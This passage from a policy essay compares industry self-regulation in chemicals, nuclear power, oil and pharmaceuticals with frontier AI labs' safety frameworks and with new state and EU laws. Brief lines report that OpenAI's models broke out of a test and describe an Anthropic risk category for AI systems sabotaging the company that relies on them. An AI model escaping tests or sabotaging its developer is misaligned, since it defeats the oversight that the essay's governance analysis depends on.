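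There were reasonable arguments that self-regulation could work anyway. Executives might be ashamed to lag behind their peers, staff might absorb new values, and firms could learn better methods from each other. But a dirty firm could join to improve its reputation and then do nothing, since membership made it look like the other members.

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how small a spill the government treated as an emergency. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated each plant's expected emissions for each year from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it on the difference between its actual and expected emissions.

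Members were larger and better known than other firms, and also dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This result disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms or plants, but that test relies only on the few that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore put little weight on the slower improvement and more on finding no sign that members improved faster.

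The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began cutting emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. Anyone looking only at the members would have seen a large improvement and might well have credited the code.

An obvious weakness of the study is that members may have counted their emissions more thoroughly than other firms, which would make them look dirtier even if they were not. Firms whose pollution is unusually hard to reduce may also have joined because they needed help, in which case their slow progress is weak evidence about the programme's effect.

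Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address this second problem. They looked for factors that made a firm more likely to join the programme but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too, although nothing else has changed there. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme should isolate the effect of membership, as long as the cleaner technology doesn't spread from New Jersey to Louisiana.

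In their sample of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, a large effect given that pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. Because the result changed so much between versions, it is a poor basis for saying that the code made pollution worse, though every version indicates that it did not noticeably reduce pollution.

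### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

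The estimated reduction in accidents is hard to believe. The slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* report that members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 a year against 1.12. The reduction comes from the model's estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the outsiders' rate. For accidents connected with the code or with chemical processes, the equivalent estimate is 6.70, which is impossible because those accidents are a subset of the total.

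The main estimates were also significant only at the 10 per cent level, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found no significant effect on fatal accidents. When they compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. They calculated that even this would save $180 million annually. The programme probably prevented some accidents in its early years, but the 69 per cent estimate is unreliable.

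Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to companies' costs to explain why a code would work for accidents and fail for pollution. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can often prevent one by paying attention, with help from workers, whose own safety is at stake. Cutting emissions may require rebuilding part of the plant, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals on the reporting list. Chief executives of leading firms also pressed laggards at regional meetings, which is easier to do about an explosion than about reported emissions.

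An accident at one chemical firm can also harm its competitors. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. The spread of harm gave members a shared interest in safety, but a code can also protect companies from each other's bad publicity without making anyone safer.

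The economists used different statistical methods for pollution and accidents, which may explain some of the contrast. Still, their explanation fits what one would expect of a promise that nobody enforces, with companies keeping the part that was cheap and useful to them.

### Sending in the auditors

King and Lenox suspected that the scheme lacked "informed outsiders", people independent enough to judge a firm and knowledgeable enough to detect its failings. The public had not been able to fill this role. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that in 1992 a consumer group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about their policies, which the code obliged them to disclose. About 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered all nine questions.

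From 2005 the association required every member to hire an independent certifier. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li and colleagues found none on accidents either, in a sample of 1,460 plants. These results suggest that the programme had lacked more than outside checks. Li and colleagues also could not detect any effect of the programme itself on accidents between 1995 and 2010. Any benefits may have been limited to its early years and the firms that joined first, and non-members may also have caught up.

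The most likely explanation is that the certifiers examined management practices. An auditor can truthfully confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste, a committee to supervise it and a manager in charge, even if the company produces as much waste as before. Outside certification could be no more demanding than the standard it applied, which the industry had written.

### Hostages of each other

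Supporters of self-regulation usually cite the American nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees described its success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and the title gives the main reason for it. Another serious accident anywhere might have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each utility had a stake in how the others ran theirs. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, gives the same motive.

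INPO's inspection teams include staff from other nuclear plants, who know where to look. The teams give each plant a rating that can affect its insurance premium, and their reports are confidential. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members resisted during the first five years, and the industry responded by giving INPO more authority. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described INPO's inspections as far more intrusive than the commission's own.

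But GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, pointed out that INPO has no legal power over its members. By contrast, the commission licenses reactors and can fine their operators or shut them down. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to close. Rees called the regulator a gorilla in the closet, and INPO can be polite because everyone knows the commission has these powers.

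Two other conditions that get less attention are the small number of utilities and the regulation that protected them from much of the usual competition. A utility in Georgia lost no customers by explaining to one in Illinois how it had avoided a shutdown. Chemical firms had thousands of competitors and more reason to keep a useful method to themselves.

INPO is a persuasive case, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Nobody has been able to compare members with non-members, because every utility that runs a reactor belongs. The federal regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, which could explain the plants' better performance. Camacho mentions that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology credited INPO in 1998 with fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output, but they relied on a model rather than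 a comparison with plants outside the scheme. There have also been near misses, as in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel down to a thin inner lining.

It also fits poorly with Beck's hope that professionals would criticise each other in public. INPO's inspectors can be blunt partly because the public never reads their reports. The outsiders who matter are the regulator and the insurers.

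The arrangement is now under strain. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme to build new kinds of reactor was in INPO's scheme for suppliers. A start-up without a working plant has less to lose from another company's accident. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully, though another, Oklo, hopes to join. The commission is also cutting back its inspections, which Nieh justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That reasoning is circular if the safety culture depends on the commission. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017) describes an earlier industry proposal to replace the commission's engineering inspections with self-assessments.

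Offshore oil shows what can happen when the state relies on an industry's rules without a strong check on them. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for drilling and also lobbied for drillers. An industry representative told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, that the standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level almost every operator could already meet. The government then copied them into its regulations. From 2004 to 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones. The comparison is rough, but many of the same companies operated in both, so the companies alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

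Self-regulation therefore seems to need firms that are all harmed when one of them fails, inspectors who understand the work and don't also lobby for the industry, measurable results, and an authority that can act when persuasion fails. Frontier AI labs are few, like the utilities, but they compete fiercely, and a lab that shares a safety lesson may reveal something about its product to rivals.

### Trials that favour the sponsor

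A company can also examine its own product, as drug makers do when they pay for clinical trials. Beck feared that knowledge would come to depend on its patrons, and researchers have measured this most often in medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 50 out of 100 independent studies reported that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall.

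The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks for bias, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Some of the gap may arise because companies have good reason to pay for large trials only of drugs they expect to work. But a sponsor can also choose a weak competitor for comparison, or give the competing drug at an unsuitable dose. A trial designed this way may still give a correct result for the comparison the company chose.

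An industry that studies its own products can also choose which results to publish. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Turner and colleagues looked up 74 trials that companies had registered with the American drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and all but one of those were published in journals. Of the 36 it considered negative or doubtful, 22 were never published, and another 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read every published article would have thought that nearly all the trials had succeeded, when only about half had. Turner and colleagues could show this because the law had given the regulator, which is outside the industry, the complete set of trials.

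### What Exxon's scientists got right

Exxon's history is almost the reverse. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, compared the warming forecasts that Exxon's scientists reported in internal documents and journal articles between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts proved accurate, depending on the test. On average they predicted warming of about 0.2 degrees Celsius per decade, and they were at least as good as those of independent academics and governments. Supran and Oreskes had criticised the company for years, but anyone can check the forecasts against temperature records.

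In October 1997 Exxon's chairman, Lee Raymond, told an oil congress in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier, contradicting what his own researchers had been reporting. The company also spent years telling the public that the science was too uncertain to justify limits on fossil fuels. Its defenders can fairly say that its scientists published much of their work, that some of the forecasts came from outside models, and that governments had similar forecasts and also did little, though none of this explains Raymond's statement.

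Knowing that an in-house finding is correct therefore tells you little about whether it will have consequences, and vice versa. Findings may even be less reliable when they have consequences. A drug company can't sell a new drug unless its trials succeed, so it has a strong motive to get favourable results. Exxon could sell oil whatever its climate models predicted, which perhaps made it easier to let the modellers be honest. Two industries are too few to prove a rule, but if a safety test can stop a product, the maker has a reason to influence the test, and somebody else needs to see all the results.

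## What the AI labs' own safety policies say and who can change them

Frontier AI labs have written tests that could stop their own products. A lab usually designs the test, runs it and decides whether the model has passed. Unlike a drug company, it then does not need a regulator's permission to sell the model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the idea for such policies to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish their own policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each agreed to say what level of danger it would find intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the danger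 below that level. The companies set the levels themselves, and the commitments were not legally binding.

### From a capability to a decision

OpenAI's first step under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is to choose which abilities of a model to watch. An ability qualifies if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, OpenAI can measure it, people could not have done the same damage with the tools of 2021, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to repair. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The 2025 version covers help with biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and the automation of AI research.

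Each ability has two thresholds, called High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process on laboratory equipment without human intervention.

To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI takes a version that rarely refuses requests and tests it on five stages of a biological attack, from the idea to the release. It decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find better ways of getting answers out of it. OpenAI may also add slower tests, such as experiments in a biology laboratory. A model at the High level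 needs safeguards before release. OpenAI can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users ask for, or limit access to people it trusts. OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had worked out what the safeguards should be.

Most of these terms leave room for argument, starting with how much help is "meaningful". OpenAI uses the scores only to inform a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so an outsider could not tell for certain from the scores that a model had crossed the line. There are decent reasons to rely on judgement, since a fixed test soon goes out of date and a high score may not mean that the model could help anyone in a real laboratory, but a judgement is also easier to bend than a number.

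xAI chose numbers. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it accepts a model that answers fewer than one in twenty requests on forbidden subjects, and that lies less than half the time on a published honesty test called MASK. Anyone with access to the model can check such figures, but a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. Meta took a different route in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. It counts a model as critical, and stops developing it, only if the model would uniquely enable somebody to carry out a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce that danger. "Uniquely" does a lot of work here, because an ability no longer counts once people can get it elsewhere.

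The labs borrow from one another. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria for choosing abilities, and that its internal reports resemble Anthropic's. A few competitors have therefore written most of the standards by which anybody can judge them, much as the chemical companies did with Responsible Care.

### Who decides that a model is too dangerous

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members, for one year at a time, and its chair. OpenAI says he may decide without the group, so its members cannot block a release by refusing to take part.

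The board of directors can overrule him. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee of the board in May 2024, and OpenAI (2025) told the Paris summit that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. This power is real, but the committee depends on what management shows it or what it thinks to ask for.

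The employees who run the tests also matter, because they prepare the evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version, gave this work to a dedicated Preparedness team. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It is a weakness that an outsider can hardly settle the question.

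Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report after that decision.

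The trustees of Anthropic's Trust have no financial stake in the company but can appoint a majority of its directors. In decisions about particular models they mostly receive briefings, though since April 2026 they can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes. They have a veto only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that rivals' models already pose similar dangers. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

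Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. Internal councils of Google and Google DeepMind then review the plan for dealing with the danger, and they must accept a written argument that the model is safe before its general release. Google DeepMind also revises the framework. It has no counterpart to Anthropic's Trust, so outsiders can appeal only to people who work for Google or sit on its parent company's board.

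None of the three companies sets a penalty for breaking its policy. Anthropic has the most detailed procedure for handling breaches. Employees can report a breach anonymously, and at least one person who can receive the reports must not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board is told about such reports every quarter. If Anthropic confirms a breach that endangers safety, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. OpenAI promises to investigate concerns and take proportionate corrective action, but it would choose that action itself, as would Anthropic.

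Anthropic also promises not to retaliate against employees who report a breach, and not to make anyone sign an agreement that would stop them raising safety concerns in public. These promises come close to the protected professional criticism that Beck wanted, and they have the same weakness, since nobody has to act on a warning. They are also less secure than the right he had in mind, because Anthropic's board could withdraw them at its next meeting.

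### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic does not have to publish the new text before the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews a proposed change and the chief executive decides, subject to the board.

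Frequent revision is reasonable, since a policy written for the models of 2023 would be of little use now, but the timing of some changes is awkward. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new version of its policy extended the interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained that short deadlines had produced hurried tests, and it listed three other lapses that nobody outside would have noticed. It concluded, among other things, that its policies needed more flexibility. A company that can rewrite a rule instead of obeying it will often find good arguments for doing so.

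Seven months later Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting models against theft, which had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and that a few employees capable of stealing one made little difference. That may well be right, but the argument would be more convincing if Anthropic had reached it when it was not about to release a model.

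The threshold for automated AI research has changed most. Under a version from March 2025, a model reached one level if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model had not reached this level, but admitted that this was becoming hard to say with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. In version 3.4 a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly the reason progress has doubled in speed. In July Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It wants the threshold to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and it concedes that this has been hard to define.

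The new policy has a separate category for AI systems that could sabotage the company that relies on them, and Anthropic has to report on that danger well before its systems reach the research threshold. Readers still cannot easily tell whether Anthropic changed the policy in 2026 because it understood the problem better or because it had come too close to the old threshold.

OpenAI had a similar difficulty. It had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but in August 2026 it was still preparing the new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, a threshold that Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* describes as theoretical until then.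 OpenAI added safeguards, but it had to work out what its strictest level required when it already had the model.

Some revisions tighten the rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that a lab should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release. These rules were stricter than those of 2025, and OpenAI adopted them after its own models had broken out of a test.

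### The end of the pledge to pause

The most important revision was version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels", a commitment repeated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). This required Anthropic to stop if it could not build the safeguards in time.

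Anthropic's new policy lists the safeguards the company plans to build whatever its rivals do and, separately, those it thinks the whole industry needs. For a model that could help design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry be able to withstand even well-funded attackers, which would probably require security close to a level that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calls SL4. The gap between the two lists is Anthropic's own estimate of how far its promises fall short of what safety requires, and few companies have ever published such an estimate.

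Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one lab stopped to build safeguards and the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the lab that stopped would lose the means to do safety research and to influence anyone. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards at least as strong as before and added the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic describes those goals as public targets it will grade itself against, "not hard commitments".

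The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and in earlier versions it reserved the right to lower the required safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Some employees and customers misread the pledge as an unbreakable promise, and Anthropic did little to correct them.

The obvious objection is that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would put a lab at a disadvantage, which is precisely when rivals carry on. Dropping the pledge because rivals carry on removes it in the very cases it was meant for. The argument also requires Anthropic to be more responsible than its competitors, and every lab believes this about itself. If they all reason this way, none will stop, though each will sincerely regret it. The Seoul text is also a problem for the argument, because it makes no exception for what competitors do.

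Anthropic seems right that a long pause by one lab would achieve little if three others kept going, but the argument is weaker against short pauses. OpenAI interrupted part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and remained one of the leading labs. Anthropic added in April that it was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it had always been free to do so, and the addition doesn't commit it to anything.

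### What the labs may do if rivals are careless

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model (one past the research threshold) if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. These are the situations in which Anthropic has the least to lose by delaying. But the most likely danger is a close race in which at least one lab is careless, and in that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

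OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If three labs adopted the same clause and one of them released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, the other two could still lower their safeguards to just above that lab's level. Each could argue that it had added little to the total risk, since anyone wanting to do harm already had access to the careless lab's model.

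In the February 2025 version of its safety policy, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

Safeguards cost money, so labs are tempted to use such clauses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Unlike the nuclear utilities, AI labs compete for the same users with the same chips, so needing a fifth more computing is a serious handicap. The policies describe this problem accurately but contain no agreement between the labs to solve it. Anthropic's remedies are to set an example, do technical research and lobby.

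### Marks from outside

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve policies that companies had published since the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria, based on risk management in older dangerous industries, for how a company identifies, measures and reduces hazards and supervises the work. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from each of the twelve would have scored 52 per cent. The grades cover only the written policies, so a low grade shows that a company has promised little or been vague, though it could do more in practice than it has written down. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy.

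*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used companies' own disclosures to check whether sixteen of them had kept eight promises made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The average score was a little over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models against theft. Some of them may have excellent security that they prefer not to describe, but the researchers were right to give no credit for it, because a promise to the public is of limited use if the public cannot check it.

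The one well-known dispute over an alleged breach of the Seoul commitments concerns Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025 but published the safety report only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

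Outside reviewers could do more if they had access to internal information. Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only when a model crosses the research threshold and the company has cut important information from the public report. The rules for choosing a reviewer are strict and exclude, for example, people in a romantic relationship with an employee. Anthropic also commissions a yearly check on whether it followed its policy, but this covers procedure rather than results, much like Responsible Care certification.

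In November 2026 OpenAI gave four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to unreleased models, training data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may describe how the cuts affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of firms but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Each group sees only what OpenAI thinks its assignment requires, which is less access than the American drug regulator had to antidepressant results, since the regulator had the complete set.

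### Beck's criteria applied to a lab

No published study appears to compare an AI lab with Beck's account point by point, so the comparison has to start from what he wrote about companies and clinics.

Beck's complaint that managers hold legislative and executive power at once closely fits the AI labs. The two people who propose changes to Anthropic's policy also decide whether a model satisfies it. At OpenAI, one person approves the rules, appoints the advisers and makes the decision. The boards provide some separation, and Anthropic's Trust provides more because its members do not profit from a release. These bodies resemble a second legislative chamber that the government created and can consult when it likes. The chemical companies of the 1980s had less separation than this, but the people who would bear the danger have no vote in these bodies.

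An AI lab carries out research and applies it within one organisation, as Beck's doctors did in the clinic. It develops a model, lets its own employees work with it, and then supplies it to millions of people. It also uses the model to help build the next one, which has no equivalent in a clinic. But doctors ran the clinic, whereas researchers at a lab work for executives and investors, which makes their position closer to that of Beck's engineers. Researchers who think a release is unwise have no professional body that can forbid it.

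The labs only partly fit Beck's account of secrecy. They train models in private, and the public sees the evidence only after they have made their decisions. Anthropic lists intellectual property among its reasons for cutting passages from a report. If Anthropic finds that a model in use inside the company is significantly more dangerous than earlier ones, it has thirty days to publish an analysis, by which time employees may have used the model for weeks. But the labs have published their thresholds years in advance, so anyone can read which dangers Anthropic and OpenAI expect and complain about them beforehand, whereas Beck's objectors had to guess what industry was planning.

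Beck's account fits worst with what the companies say about themselves. He described people who transform society without meaning to, whereas OpenAI's declared aim is to build machines with general intelligence. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company warned that AI which improves itself without safeguards could become "a danger to people", and said that whether to go ahead must depend on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to act quickly. Beck expected outsiders to make experts acknowledge hazards, and he says little about manufacturers who warn of the hazards themselves while continuing to make the product.

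The labs' warnings may advertise the power of their products, and rules may burden smaller rivals, but neither shows that the danger is imaginary or that the people describing it are insincere. The more serious problem is that the labs announce changes to their policies rather than ask permission for them. They no longer claim, as industry did in Beck's account, that progress is bound to be good for everyone. But they still believe that competition leaves only one way forward, and Anthropic's case for version 3.0 of its safety policy depends on that belief.

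Laws in California and the European Union have already led OpenAI to write a companion to its own safety policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May 2026. Under OpenAI's own policy, a harm is severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. It also covers the manipulation of public opinion, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list of tracked dangers a year earlier.

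## What legislatures and the public have had to say about AI

OpenAI wrote its second safety policy because lawmakers in California and the European Union required one, so elected politicians have had some effect. Beck expected laws about technology, but he thought they would come after companies had invested and would leave the technology itself alone. One way to test this on frontier AI is to ask who decides, under each law, how much danger is acceptable. Lawmakers can set the limit themselves, let the company set it and require only that it write and follow safety rules, or add a check by someone outside the company.

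### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That draft mostly regulated uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and contained no duties for general-purpose models. Governments and members of the European Parliament added these duties during the negotiations, when such models were already on sale. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the new duties with codes of conduct. Beck would have predicted roughly this, since France and Germany each had a promising start-up to protect.

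The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but the Act sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, leaves most of that to the developer too. Independent experts drafted it with advice from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. A company that signs defines its own levels of risk, explains which it considers acceptable and sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. It normally also has to let outside evaluators test the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it may show its compliance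 in another way.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. None of the American state laws gives a public authority as much power to block a model, although a company in Europe does not need approval before it starts selling. The power is too new for anyone to know whether the Commission will use it against a large American company.

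### Rules that a company writes for itself

California was the first American state to pass a statute specifically about frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on their models, follow those frameworks, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

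This is a change, since none of the labs had attached a penalty to breaking its own policy. But the law still lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. A lab in Anthropic's position in February 2026, with a pledge it no longer wanted to keep, could still drop it and explain why.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. A lab's board cannot withdraw this protection, so it comes closer than the labs' own promises to the right Beck wanted for engineers.

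California's legislators had wanted to require more of developers. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, but Newsom vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 would have made each large developer hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the attorney general. The legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

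New York's legislature tried to set a limit itself. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Although "unreasonable" is vague, courts regularly apply it to manufacturers, and it would have given someone other than the company the final decision on whether a risk was acceptable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with legislative leaders. The amendments removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53, though they also created a state office to oversee developers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

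Beck attributes weak laws to politicians finding out too late. That doesn't quite fit either state, because both governors had a stronger bill in front of them and chose a weaker one. He may still be right about politicians' motives, since a governor whose budget depends on taxes from the technology industry has good reason not to frighten it.

### Auditors

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill covers large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It largely copies SB 53, but also requires each developer, from 2028, to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs. It must describe any important departure from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and name everyone who worked on the audit. The attorney general and the state's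 emergency agency can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework but doesn't judge the quality of the framework, so a developer with a vague one will be easy to certify. Certifiers did much the same for Responsible Care, with no measurable effect on the chemical companies' emissions. However, no attorney general was entitled to read those certifiers' reports, and managers may take more care over an audit that a prosecutor will see.

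The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who is working on a similar bill, told a conference in Washington that his colleagues were trying to find a way round this conflict of interest. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, replied that lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure (both reported in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

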